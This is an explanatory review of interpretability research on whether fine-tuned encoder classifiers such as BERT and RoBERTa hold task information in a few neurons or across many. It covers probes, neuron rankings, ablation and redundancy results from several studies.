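# Is task information localised or distributed across the neurons of fine-tuned Transformer encoders?

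## Neurons in an encoder classifier, and what localised and distributed mean

An encoder classifier is a neural network that reads a whole text at once and assigns it a label, such as positive or negative for a film review. The standard example is BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. BERT is a Transformer, a stack of layers in which the representation of each word draws on all the other words. The researchers first trained it on unlabelled text. Users then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of one task.

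A fine-tuned classifier outputs a label without a reason. Researchers who look for the reason inside the network often point to one neuron or a small group of neurons, where a neuron is one of the thousands of numbers the network computes on the way to the label. Such an explanation works only if the information about the task sits in those neurons. Researchers call task information localised if it sits in one or a few neurons and distributed if it is spread across many. But "localised" covers several separate claims and "neuron" has two meanings, so two papers can seem to disagree when they have measured different things.

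### From a sentence to a label

BERT splits a sentence such as "The film is slow but good." into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000 ("flightless" becomes "flight" and "less"). It adds a special classification token (CLS) at the front and a separator token at the end, so these six words and a full stop become nine tokens. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two models described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers. That vector is the sum of one vector for the token, one for its position and one for which of two sentences it belongs to (some tasks use pairs).

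The nine vectors then pass through 12 layers, each with two parts. Self-attention combines information from all nine positions, using a different weighted combination for each position. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its result to its input, so the 768 numbers that leave a layer at each position accumulate contributions from every layer below.

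After layer 12 the classifier discards eight of the nine vectors and keeps the one at CLS. The words "slow" and "good" can affect the label only through what self-attention has already moved to that position. The vector goes to the classification head, the small output part that turns it into one score per label. Devlin and colleagues use a single weight matrix with one row of 768 weights for each label. For two labels that makes 1,536 new weights, on top of about 110 million in the model. Writing $c_i$ for the coordinates of the CLS vector, the margin between the two labels is

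$$s_{\text{pos}} - s_{\text{neg}} = \sum_{i=1}^{768} (w_{\text{pos},i} - w_{\text{neg},i})\, c_i$$

A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. For example, scores of 2.1 for positive and −0.4 for negative give a probability of about 92% for positive. The margin between the scores could come from three large terms or seven hundred small ones. The formula doesn't determine which, so it has to be measured, and the answer can differ from one fine-tuned model to the next.

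In practice, the head often has one more step. The *BERT* documentation for Hugging Face's software library, which many researchers use, describes a linear layer and a squashing function (tanh) between the CLS vector and the label scores. The sum above then runs over the coordinates of the transformed vector, each of which already mixes all 768 coordinates of the original.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights, in both the encoder and the head. Devlin and colleagues warn that the CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning, because pre-training shaped it for judging whether one sentence follows another. Results from experiments on a frozen encoder, whose weights researchers leave unchanged, may therefore not apply to a fine-tuned classifier.

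Five English datasets recur in the experiments:

- SST-2: single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative.
- IMDB: whole film reviews, positive or negative.
- QNLI: a question paired with a sentence, where the label states whether the sentence contains the answer.
- MNLI: pairs of sentences, where the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.
- AG News: news articles sorted into four topics.

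### Two things called a neuron

In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the output of any component. In this sense, each layer of BERT-base outputs 768 neurons at each token position, for a total of 9,216 across its 12 layers. "Hidden dimension" is the clearer name for these neurons.

Other researchers mean a unit inside the feed-forward block. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, are among them. Neuron by neuron, the block in BERT-base computes

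$$a_j = f(\mathbf{k}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j), \qquad \text{output} = \mathbf{d} + \sum_{j=1}^{3072} a_j\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector at one position, $f$ is a nonlinear function, and $b_j$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are constants that the network learns in training. The block thus expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies $f$ to each of them separately, and then compresses the result back to 768. Each of the 3,072 intermediate values $a_j$ is the activation of one feed-forward neuron. It has its own incoming weights ($\mathbf{k}_j$), which determine what activates it, and its own outgoing weights ($\mathbf{v}_j$), which determine what it adds to the hidden vector. The 12 layers hold 36,864 such neurons.

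A result about feed-forward neurons need not hold for hidden dimensions, or vice versa, because the connections between them are many-to-many. A single feed-forward neuron adds something to all 768 hidden dimensions, so a signal in one neuron can reach the next layer as a slight shift in hundreds of them. Similarly, one informative hidden dimension may be the sum of small contributions from thousands of feed-forward neurons. Switching off a feed-forward neuron removes one contribution from one layer, while switching off a hidden dimension removes everything the layers so far have added to that dimension.

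Feed-forward units and hidden dimensions also differ mathematically. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) note in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* that some researchers reserve the word "neuron" for feed-forward units because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, which makes the individual unit a natural thing to study. The same is not true of hidden dimensions. Leaving aside the rescaling steps between blocks, one could rotate the hidden space so that every coordinate became a mix of the old ones, adjust the weights to match, and get the same labels. Blicharz and Grunwald still study hidden dimensions, arguing that single coordinates in BERT do carry their own signal. One known example is the outlier dimensions, a handful of coordinates with unusually large variance.

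Both kinds of neuron can hold the same information. Vijayakumar (2023), in *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, reports an experiment in which classifiers recovered parts of speech from feed-forward activations about as well as from BERT's hidden vectors. The experiment compared whole layers, so it doesn't show how many neurons of either kind a classifier would need.

### Probes, rankings, ablation and patching

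A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train on recorded activations to test what they can read from them. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, train a linear probe with weights $\theta$ by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(t_i \mid w_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The first term rewards correct predictions of the property $t_i$ for each word $w_i$. The $\lambda_1$ penalty pushes most weights to zero, so that the probe relies on a few neurons, while the $\lambda_2$ penalty spreads weight over groups of neurons that vary together. How localised a property looks therefore depends partly on the strength of these penalties. Durrani and colleagues choose them by searching for a large gap between the best and worst neurons with little loss of accuracy. They also retrain the probe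 on randomly assigned labels to check that it has not just memorised the words.

A neuron ranking orders neurons by their estimated importance for a label, a class or a task. Durrani and colleagues rank neurons by the size of the probe's weights, then retrain the probe on the top 1% of neurons, then 2% and so on, until its accuracy is within 1% of the accuracy with all neurons. Wang and colleagues rank neurons without training a probe, by how often a neuron's activation is above its average when the label is positive and below it when the label is negative, or the reverse.

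Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with something uninformative (zero, the neuron's average or random noise) and measuring how the output changes. This is simple for one neuron but hard for groups, because 9,216 hidden dimensions already form about 42 million pairs. Sajjad and colleagues point out that an exact search for groups is computationally intractable, so every practical method approximates and can miss the group that matters. The replacement value may also be one that the rest of the network never receives on real text.

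Activation patching replaces the activations of chosen neurons on one input with those recorded on another. A researcher might run the classifier on a negative review, insert the values that the chosen neurons took on a positive one, and see whether the predicted label changes.

### Four claims behind the word "localised"

Someone who calls task information localised may mean any of these:

- A small set of neurons predicts the label. A probe that sees only those activations does nearly as well as one that sees them all.
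- Changing a small set of neurons changes the output.
- Removing a small set of neurons destroys the classifier's performance.
- A small set of neurons serves this task, or this class, and no other.

Papers call a set of neurons "sufficient" either because it predicts the label or because changing it is enough to flip the output. They call a set "necessary" if removing it destroys performance.

A neuron can predict the label perfectly even if removing it doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a toy classifier has two neurons, both of which are 1 on every positive text and 0 on every negative text. Either neuron alone predicts the label perfectly. The classifier outputs "positive" when the sum of the two neurons is at least 1. If one neuron is set to zero, the sum on a positive text falls from 2 to 1, which is still enough, so accuracy stays at 100%.

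Suppose instead that the threshold is 2. The activations are the same, so a probe would recover the same information from them, but removing either neuron now makes every output negative.

| The classifier outputs "positive" if | Accuracy, intact | One neuron set to 0 | Both set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sum is at least 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| the sum is at least 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Whether a neuron is necessary thus depends on how the rest of the network uses it, which probing the neuron alone cannot determine. The result of patching also depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron, as well as on the direction of the patch. With the threshold at 1, copying one neuron's value from a positive text into a negative one flips the output, while copying from negative to positive leaves it unchanged. The example has only one task, so it cannot show whether the neurons serve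 any others.

A result close to the toy case appears in a real encoder, though a frozen one. Blicharz and Grunwald trained linear probes on BERT's hidden dimensions at the CLS token, across all 12 layers, to separate human text from the output of six language models. For each language model, 45 to 62 of the 9,216 dimensions were selected consistently across repeated runs. A probe restricted to those dimensions reached 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for a probe using all 9,216. Yet replacing the selected dimensions (53 to 92 in a given run) with their averages lowered the full probe's accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six language models and by about one point for the sixth. Inserting the selected dimensions' values from machine text into human text flipped between 1% and 8% of the probe's decisions, at least ten times as many as doing the same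 with random sets of the same size.

The ablation result probably understates how much ablation would harm a running classifier's performance. Blicharz and Grunwald edited stored activations that the probe reads from all layers together, so changing layer 3 did not affect layer 4. In a running fine-tuned classifier, the same change would also alter what later layers compute.

### Local and distributed representation

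Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a representation local when a network uses one computing element for each thing it represents. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element takes part in representing many things. They also held that the two can coexist at different scales, with separate modules for very different kinds of content and distributed patterns inside each module. Evidence that an encoder's task information sits mostly in the top layers therefore doesn't show whether it is confined to a few neurons there or spread across many. Distributed information is also not necessarily redundant, that is, available from several separate sets of neurons. Three on-off units can encode eight classes as eight patterns, but losing any one unit leaves each class indistinguishable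 from one other, because no unit duplicates another.

This contrast has led to three views of fine-tuned encoders. The few-neurons view, which draws on findings like those of Wang and colleagues, holds that a small number of identifiable neurons carry the task information and that disturbing them does disproportionate damage. The redundancy view holds that many overlapping sets of neurons carry the same task information, as Durrani and colleagues found for grammatical and other linguistic properties, so any short list of neurons is one of many that would work. The wrong-unit view holds that the network encodes what it has learned as directions across many neurons, possibly more directions than it has neurons (known as superposition), so a single neuron has no stable meaning. The few-neurons and redundancy views are both compatible with a small set of neurons predicting the label, but they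 differ on what happens when those neurons are removed.

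## The case that a few neurons carry the task

The strongest results for the view that a few neurons carry the task come from RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT. Wang and colleagues found single feed-forward neurons in RoBERTa-base, which has the same layout as BERT-base, that matched the full model on several tasks.

### Scoring one neuron at a time

Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa with prompt tuning instead of ordinary fine-tuning. This method puts trainable vectors, called soft prompts (127 in this study), in front of the text and keeps all the model's weights frozen. The model fills in a blank with a label word such as "Positive" or "Negative", much as it filled in missing words during pre-training. Training adjusts the soft prompts until the right word becomes likely.

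Each soft prompt takes up a position in the sequence, so every feed-forward neuron has an activation there. Wang and colleagues measured how well one such activation, by itself, separates two labels. They call the result the neuron's predictivity and compute it in five steps:

1. For one neuron $\mathcal{N}$ and one soft prompt $p$, average the activation over all training texts. This average is the baseline.
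2. For each text in a held-out development set, guess the positive label if the activation is above the baseline and the negative label if it isn't. The share of correct guesses is $\text{Acc}(\mathcal{N}, p)$.
3. Take the larger of $\text{Acc}$ and $1 - \text{Acc}$. A neuron that guesses right only 10% of the time is as informative as one that guesses right 90% of the time, because one can reverse its guesses.
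4. Keep the result for the best of the 127 soft prompts.
5. Repeat the prompt tuning five times from different random starts and average the five results.

Written as one formula, with $P_k$ for the soft prompts of run $k$:

$$\text{Pred}(\mathcal{N}) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \max_{p \in P_k} \, \max\bigl(\text{Acc}(\mathcal{N},p),\; 1-\text{Acc}(\mathcal{N},p)\bigr)$$

The highest-scoring neurons are the "skill neurons". The score doesn't use a probe, so it can't reflect something that a probe has learned itself.

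Two of the seven tasks, MNLI and TweetEval (tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral), have three labels. Wang and colleagues split each of these tasks into two yes-or-no questions, found the top neuron for each question and trained a logistic regression on the two neurons' activations. They kept only the business and sport topics from AG News, and only companies and athletes from DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries. The table gives accuracies in percent. For the last column, they ran the same search in a RoBERTa with random weights and random prompts.

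| Task | Whole model, prompt tuning | Top skill neuron | Top neuron, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 52.8 |
| IMDB | 91.6 | 92.0 | 58.0 |
| QNLI | 85.7 | 86.0 | 54.3 |
| AG News (two topics) | 98.8 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| DBpedia (two topics) | 99.7 | 99.8 | 60.9 |
| MNLI (two neurons) | 76.8 | 74.7 | 32.2 |
| TweetEval (two neurons) | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.3 |

On the five tasks with two labels, one neuron comes within half a point of the whole model. The AG News and DBpedia results are the least surprising, since business and sport are easy to tell apart. Even with a hand-written, untuned prompt, the top neuron reached 95.9% on AG News and 99.2% on DBpedia. The results on SST-2, IMDB and QNLI are stronger evidence that a few neurons carry the task.

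The search somewhat inflates the best neuron's score. It covers 36,864 neurons at 127 positions, or about 4.7 million candidates, and Wang and colleagues' definition of predictivity uses the same examples to pick the best neuron and to score it. But the last column of the table shows roughly how large this inflation can be. With random weights, the best neuron gets only 52.8% on SST-2, so luck in the search explains very little of the 91.6%.

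TweetEval is the exception. Wang and colleagues describe skill neurons as comparable to prompt tuning on all seven tasks, but on TweetEval the top two neurons score 14 points lower than prompt tuning and only about 8 points higher than the neurons from a random network. Having three labels can't fully explain the gap, because two neurons are nearly enough for MNLI, which also has three.

### Disturbing skill neurons

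To test whether the model depends on these neurons, Wang and colleagues also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to neuron activations while the model was running. They added it to more and more neurons, either from the highest-ranked down or in random order. On every task, accuracy fell much faster when they started with the skill neurons.

This is evidence that the ranking picks out neurons the model uses. It is weaker evidence that only a few matter, because the damage builds up as the noise reaches a larger share of all neurons. The same amount of noise also disturbs neurons with a narrow range of activation more than those with a wide range.

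A pruning experiment comes closer to testing whether a small group of neurons is enough. In the top nine layers, Wang and colleagues let only the top 2% of neurons (roughly 550 of 27,648) respond to the text and fixed the rest at their baseline activations. Prompt tuning on this reduced model reached 89.3% on SST-2 (compared with 91.8% for the full model), 87.6% on IMDB (91.6%), 81.0% on QNLI (85.7%) and 70.0% on MNLI (76.8%). On TweetEval it reached 69.0%, almost the full model's 70.0%, so several hundred neurons provided the information that two neurons lacked on that task.

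Several hundred neurons is a small fraction of 27,648 but far more than one, and a list of 550 neurons would not be a useful explanation. The bottom three layers and all the self-attention also stayed intact. Wang and colleagues give no figure for a random 2% of neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that these particular neurons were needed.

Wang and colleagues also found that neuron rankings were more alike for tasks of the same type, such as SST-2 and IMDB, than for tasks of different types. The differences between tasks grew towards the top layers. Adding noise to the neurons that rank highest for SST-2 or IMDB also reduced accuracy on TweetEval much more than adding noise to random neurons did. The rankings hardly depend on the label words, since they still had an average rank correlation of 0.87 when random words replaced "Positive" and "Negative".

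Wang and colleagues also looked at whether the top SST-2 neuron merely reacts to sentiment words. They concluded that it doesn't, since the words that activate it most include "starters", "village" and "mafia". But the words at the opposite end of their lists include negative ones such as "sham", "bogus", "uneven", "unnatural", "repression", "illegal" and "refuse", so individual negative words may explain part of what this neuron does.

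The result depends on how the neurons are ranked. Wang and colleagues repeated the noise experiment with an older measure, the "selectivity index" that Morcos and colleagues had used in 2018 to argue that selective neurons are no more important than others. Ranked that way, the top neurons in the same model were no more important than random ones, so a researcher using only this measure would have concluded that no small group of neurons stood out.

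### Would skill neurons survive fine-tuning?

All the accuracies above come from a model with frozen weights. Wang and colleagues argue that the skill neurons already existed after pre-training and that prompt tuning only reveals them. In support, they show that they can also find predictive neurons with untuned prompts. With a human-written prompt, the top neuron's accuracy was 83.3% on SST-2, 75.1% on IMDB and 65.2% on QNLI, well above the random network but well below the tuned prompts. On MNLI and TweetEval, where its accuracy was 40.5% and 48.6%, the advantage over the random network was small or absent.

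They then tried two other ways of adapting the model. Adapter tuning inserts small new layers and trains only those, while BitFit trains only the constants that the model adds at each step (the $b_j$ and $\mathbf{d}$ of the feed-forward block, and similar terms elsewhere). With both methods, adding noise to the skill neurons found with prompt tuning still lowered accuracy more than adding noise to random neurons, so these neurons also matter when the model is adapted in other ways.

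But Wang and colleagues point out that adapters and BitFit also leave each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both, so it could alter what activates a skill neuron or what the neuron contributes. An ordinary classifier also has no soft prompts, which were important for finding skill neurons. When Wang and colleagues instead scored neurons by their average or maximum activation on the words of the text, they found hardly any that were highly predictive. They suspect that methods other than prompt tuning could also find skill neurons, but left these to future work.

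The experiments cover only one model, English text and feed-forward neurons. They provide strong evidence that a pre-trained encoder contains single neurons from which one can read a task label, but much weaker evidence about encoders after full fine-tuning.

### One dimension of a fully fine-tuned encoder

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned all the weights of four encoders: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT that shares weights across layers) and DistilBERT (a compressed copy of BERT). They used five tasks with two labels each: SST-2, QNLI, RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) and QQP (whether two questions mean the same). They trained each encoder on each task with four random seeds.

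Their neurons are hidden dimensions of the vector that represents the whole text after the last layer. They were interested in outlier dimensions, which they define as dimensions with at least five times the average variance. For each fine-tuned model they took the dimension $\rho$ with the largest variance of all, estimated its mean $\mu_\rho$ from 500 training texts and classified new texts with a single threshold:

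$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_\rho > \mu_\rho + \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The shift $\epsilon$ ranged from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5. Rudman and colleagues chose the value that gave the best accuracy on training data, reversed the inequality if that worked better, and then tested the rule on validation data. Later they applied the same rule to all the other dimensions and recorded the best one for each model and task. The table shows average accuracy over the five tasks, in percent.

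| Encoder | Full classifier | Dimension with the largest variance | Best single dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 85.38 | 80.13 | 83.67 |
| BERT | 83.58 | 69.43 | 82.21 |
| RoBERTa | 88.17 | 71.21 | 87.66 |
| DistilBERT | 80.48 | 63.94 | 76.62 |

Used alone, the dimension with the largest variance loses about 5 points for ALBERT and 14 to 17 for the other three encoders. These losses understate the problem because always giving the most common answer already scores 68.38% on MRPC. On SST-2, RoBERTa falls from 94.35% to 63.85%. GPT-2, a decoder that Rudman and colleagues also fine-tuned, loses only about 2 points on average, so decoder results would overstate how well this dimension works in encoders. Variance alone is therefore a poor guide to the single most informative dimension in BERT or RoBERTa.

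The last column supports the few-neurons view much more strongly. In BERT and RoBERTa, the best single dimension nearly always does about as well as the full classifier. These figures are probably a little too high, because the score of the best of 768 dimensions will be partly due to luck. On RTE, the best dimension beat the full classifier in all four encoders, by up to 4% in RoBERTa. But luck can't explain a result such as BERT's on SST-2, where one dimension reached 91.37% and the full classifier 91.86%.

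The QNLI results can support either side. The full BERT classifier reaches 90.11% accuracy. The dimension with the largest variance reaches only 69.69% on its own, but the one with the fifth-largest variance loses just 0.56% relative to the full classifier. This supports the few-neurons view, because one number out of 768 is enough to do the task. But Rudman and colleagues found several outlier dimensions in the same vector that could each do it with high accuracy, so the result also fits the redundancy view. If several dimensions can each replace the classifier, identifying one of them doesn't explain what the classifier relies on.

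There is a simple reason to expect several. Suppose the average vectors for the two labels differ by $d_i$ in dimension $i$, that the labels are equally common, and that the dimension has variance $\sigma_i^2$ within each label. Its total variance is then

$$\text{Var}(x_i) = \sigma_i^2 + \frac{d_i^2}{4}$$

A larger gap $d_i$ increases both the accuracy of a threshold on the dimension and the dimension's total variance. If fine-tuning separates the two labels along a direction that involves many dimensions, it will produce many dimensions that have high variance and predict the label.

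The data fit this account fairly well. Rudman and colleagues found a strong correlation between a dimension's variance and its accuracy for most models and tasks, though steps of 0.5 are coarse for a dimension that barely varies, which may explain some of the correlation. They counted 2 outlier dimensions in BERT before fine-tuning and 62 after it, combining all tasks and seeds. The variance of the largest rose from 0.10 to 4.87. The dimension with the largest variance may still predict poorly if most of its variance comes from something other than the task. Earlier work they cite traces the outliers of pre-trained models to differences in word frequency.

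Dimensions that are outliers before fine-tuning remain outliers after it, and a small group recurs across tasks and seeds. In RoBERTa, some dimensions are outliers for every task and seed, while BERT and DistilBERT share the same four most common outliers. This partly supports the few-neurons view, because a researcher would know where to look in a newly fine-tuned model. However, the same dimensions serve sentiment, paraphrase and question answering, so they are not dedicated to any one task.

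Rudman and colleagues' result is only about prediction, because they did not remove the best dimensions to test whether the classifier still worked without them. The AI-text detection experiment on frozen BERT shows that a set of dimensions can be predictive without being necessary.

### Counting the neurons behind facts and stereotypes

Researchers have also traced single predictions, rather than whole tasks, to a few neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, had BERT-base complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is …" and attributed each fact to about four feed-forward neurons. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, replied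 that the same method links neurons to grammar just as easily. They traced BERT's choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" to one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. But setting such neurons to zero overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices. They conclude that information is concentrated in these neurons, while the final decision depends on the rest of the model. Both studies used pre-trained BERT without fine-tuning.

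Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, applied the method of Dai and colleagues to stereotypes and included fine-tuned encoders. They collected 1,018 stereotypes in nine categories, such as age, religion and nationality, and had a language model write ten sentences for each with the social group left out. For example, BERT has to fill the gap in "… are often accused of lacking work ethic" with "young people". They tested cased and uncased versions of BERT-base and BERT-large, and five copies of BERT-large trained further on software-engineering texts, four of them as classifiers (for incivility, tone, sentiment and type of requirement).

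The method gives each feed-forward neuron a score for each sentence. If $\bar{w}_i$ is the neuron's actual activation and $P(w)$ is the probability of the missing word when the neuron has activation $w$, the score is

$$\text{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

Dai and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps. Their formula changes only one neuron at a time, so the integral equals $P(\bar{w}_i) - P(0)$, the probability the model loses if that neuron alone is set to zero. A neuron therefore gets a low score if another neuron can replace it. In the toy classifier that needs only one of its two neurons, both would score zero. The method is good at finding information stored in one place but tends to miss information stored in several.

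For each sentence, Dai and colleagues select the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score. They keep those selected in at least 70% of the sentences for the same fact, then raise or lower the 70% threshold in steps of 5 points until the average list has between two and five neurons. A result of "about four neurons" thus follows from the procedure. They also ranked neurons by raw activation and adjusted that ranking in the same way. This gave an average of 3.96 neurons, but setting those to zero lowered the right answer's probability by only 1.47%. The two rankings therefore differ in the effect of removing the neurons but hardly in how many neurons they select.

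Voria and colleagues report that they kept the original settings. They found on average 1.28 to 2.49 neurons per stereotype in the four pre-trained models, compared with 5 to 88 when they ranked neurons by raw activation, and they take the contrast as evidence that stereotypes are localised. However, the averages below two suggest that they did not enforce the original minimum of two neurons, and the raw-activation counts of up to 88 exceed the maximum of five. That leaves the cut-off at 20% of the highest score, which keeps many neurons if the scores are fairly even and very few if one neuron stands out. The contrast may therefore reflect how the two kinds of score are spread as much as where BERT holds the stereotype.

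Suppose one neuron scores 1.0 and 200 others score 0.15 each. The rule would report a single neuron, although it accounts for only about 3% of the total. A cut-off at 10% would report all 201. Neither cut-off has special standing, and *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* (2025), a study of text-retrieval models that uses the same kind of score, sets it at 10%. Niu and colleagues likewise object that the counts depend on adjustable thresholds. A count at one cut-off doesn't show whether the reported neurons are decisive or only score slightly higher than many others.

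The counts rose after fine-tuning, from 1.88 neurons in the original BERT-large to between 3.74 and 4.92 in the four classifiers. Voria and colleagues describe this as a moderate increase that leaves the stereotypes localised. But the lists also overlapped more. Two different stereotypes shared an average of 0.28 neurons in the original model, about 15% of a list, and 1.26 to 1.40 in the classifiers, roughly a third. The fifth model, which was further trained to fill gaps in requirements documents, stayed near the original on both measures (2.00 neurons, 0.30 shared). The classifiers may differ because their training does nothing to preserve the model's ability to fill gaps, which would make their scores less meaningful.

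Voria and colleagues then set neurons to zero for a whole category of stereotypes at a time, which removed 13 to 20 neurons on average instead of one to five. They measured perplexity, which rises as the model assigns a lower probability to the missing word. In uncased BERT-base, the perplexity ratio was 2.34 for the targeted category and 2.03 for sentences from other categories, so most of the effect was not specific to the target. The difference was larger in cased BERT-base (1.93 and 1.30).

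These ratios are somewhat ambiguous. Voria and colleagues describe the pre-trained models as showing rises of 70% to 130%, which treats a ratio of 2 as a doubling. On that reading, the sentiment classifier's ratio of 0.97 would be a slight fall, yet their significance test gives a value that is possible only if perplexity rose in all 81 comparisons. On either reading, removing the neurons harmed performance on the targeted category more than on the others in every model. They don't compare this effect with that of removing the same number of random neurons.

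Removing the stereotype neurons made almost no difference to the fine-tuned classifiers. Those for incivility, tone and sentiment kept the same accuracy to three decimal places, and the one for requirement type improved slightly. All the losses that Voria and colleagues report on these tasks came from a copy of BERT-large that had not been trained on them. The three to five neurons per stereotype therefore affect how these encoders fill in a missing word, but the classifiers' labels do not depend on them.

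## The case that many neurons carry the task redundantly

Researchers can test whether a few neurons hold all the information about a task by discarding those neurons and training a new probe on the rest. If the new probe does almost as well, the remaining neurons held the information too. Much of the evidence of this kind for language models comes from one group, at the Qatar Computing Research Institute and partner universities, which has used much the same method since 2018.

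### Ranking neurons by a probe's weights

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method under the name linguistic correlation analysis. It starts from the linear probe described earlier, with its $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ penalties (an elastic net). The $\lambda_2$ penalty matters for detecting redundancy because, without it, a probe trained on ten nearly identical neurons tends to give one a nonzero weight and the other nine a weight of zero.

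The probe has a separate set of weights for each label, such as noun or verb. The method turns them into one ranking:

1. For each label, sort the neurons by the absolute size of their weights.
2. Choose a small percentage $p$ and take, for each label, the top neurons that together make up $p$% of that label's total weight.
3. Put all these neurons at the head of the ranking.
4. Raise $p$ a little, append the neurons that newly qualify, and repeat until the ranking is complete.

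Dalvi and colleagues then tested the ranking in two ways. In the masking test, they kept the trained probe and set every neuron outside a chosen group to zero. In the retraining test, they trained a new probe on the chosen group alone. Their models were LSTMs, an older alternative to Transformers that reads a text word by word, and were trained for translation or language modelling, not text classification. The table gives the percentage accuracy in predicting English parts of speech.

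| Model and test | All neurons | Top 10% | Bottom 10% | Top 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, masking | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| Translation, retraining | 93.5 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 91.2 | 87.2 |
| Language model, masking | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 72.4 | 24.7 |
| Language model, retraining | 92.9 | 85.8 | 62.4 | 89.4 | 79.2 |

In the translation model, the bottom 10% of neurons give only 15.8% accuracy under masking, but 80.6% after the probe is retrained. The first probe had given them little weight because better neurons were available. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across neurons but skewed towards the top ones, since the top group always beats the bottom group of the same size. The skew can be large, as with German parts of speech in a language model, where the top 10% reached 87.2% after retraining and the bottom 10% only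 41.7%.

Giving each English word its most frequent part of speech, regardless of context, scores 91.6% on the same data. A group of neurons could therefore reach 80.6% with only partial information about the word's identity, so these figures don't show that the bottom neurons hold much grammar.

### Random and bottom neurons in BERT

Durrani and colleagues (2023) ran the retraining test on pre-trained Transformers and also tested randomly chosen groups of neurons. They joined the outputs of the embedding layer and all 12 layers above it into one vector of 9,984 dimensions. The probes predicted parts of speech, semantic tags (such as person or location) and the division of sentences into phrases. The table gives accuracies in percent. The top, random and bottom groups each contain 5% of the neurons (499) for parts of speech and semantic tags, and 10% for phrases.

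| Model and property | All neurons | Top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, parts of speech | 96.16 | 95.92 | 94.12 | 93.20 |
| BERT, semantic tags | 92.11 | 92.18 | 90.01 | 90.00 |
| BERT, phrases | 95.09 | 94.99 | 92.57 | 91.60 |
| RoBERTa, parts of speech | 96.72 | 96.48 | 94.38 | 93.21 |
| RoBERTa, semantic tags | 93.13 | 92.96 | 91.17 | 90.70 |
| RoBERTa, phrases | 94.68 | 94.80 | 93.10 | 92.11 |

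The top-ranked group of neurons matches the full set, but a random group of the same size loses less than 3 points and the bottom-ranked group less than 4. In multilingual BERT, the ranking made almost no difference. On English part-of-speech tagging, the top, random and bottom 5% of neurons scored 94.60%, 94.55% and 94.48%, and all the neurons together scored 94.48%.

Word identity can't explain these results as easily as it can the LSTM results. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) trained probes on BERT's embedding layer, which has no information about the surrounding words. They reached 89.6% on parts of speech but only 77.5% on phrases. The bottom 10% of BERT's neurons reached 91.6% on phrases, so they must hold a good deal of information about context.

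In BERT too, part-of-speech accuracy fell from 96.16% to 28.45% when Durrani and colleagues kept a random 20% of neurons and set the rest to zero without retraining the probe. A new probe could still extract the information, but the old probe's weights relied on a different mixture of neurons. A deployed classifier's head and later layers have fixed weights, like the old probe. The retraining results therefore show that many groups of neurons contain the information, but not that a classifier would keep working if it lost most of its neurons.

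The redundancy also means that removing a few neurons does little harm, at least to a probe. In the AI-text detection experiment on frozen BERT, replacing fewer than 1% of the dimensions with their averages hardly affected a probe that still had access to the rest. This is a far milder test than masking 80% of the neurons.

### Which properties need many neurons

The number of neurons needed for a property depends on the property and on how much accuracy the researcher is willing to lose. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) compared BERT with XLNet, a Transformer of the same size trained to predict words in varying orders. They looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons whose accuracy came within half a point of the full set's. Both models needed 400 neurons for parts of speech, 400 for semantic tags, 1,000 for phrases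 and 1,500 for supertags, which are detailed labels for a word's role in the sentence's syntax. When they allowed a loss of two points, supertags needed only about 700 neurons in each model, less than half as many.

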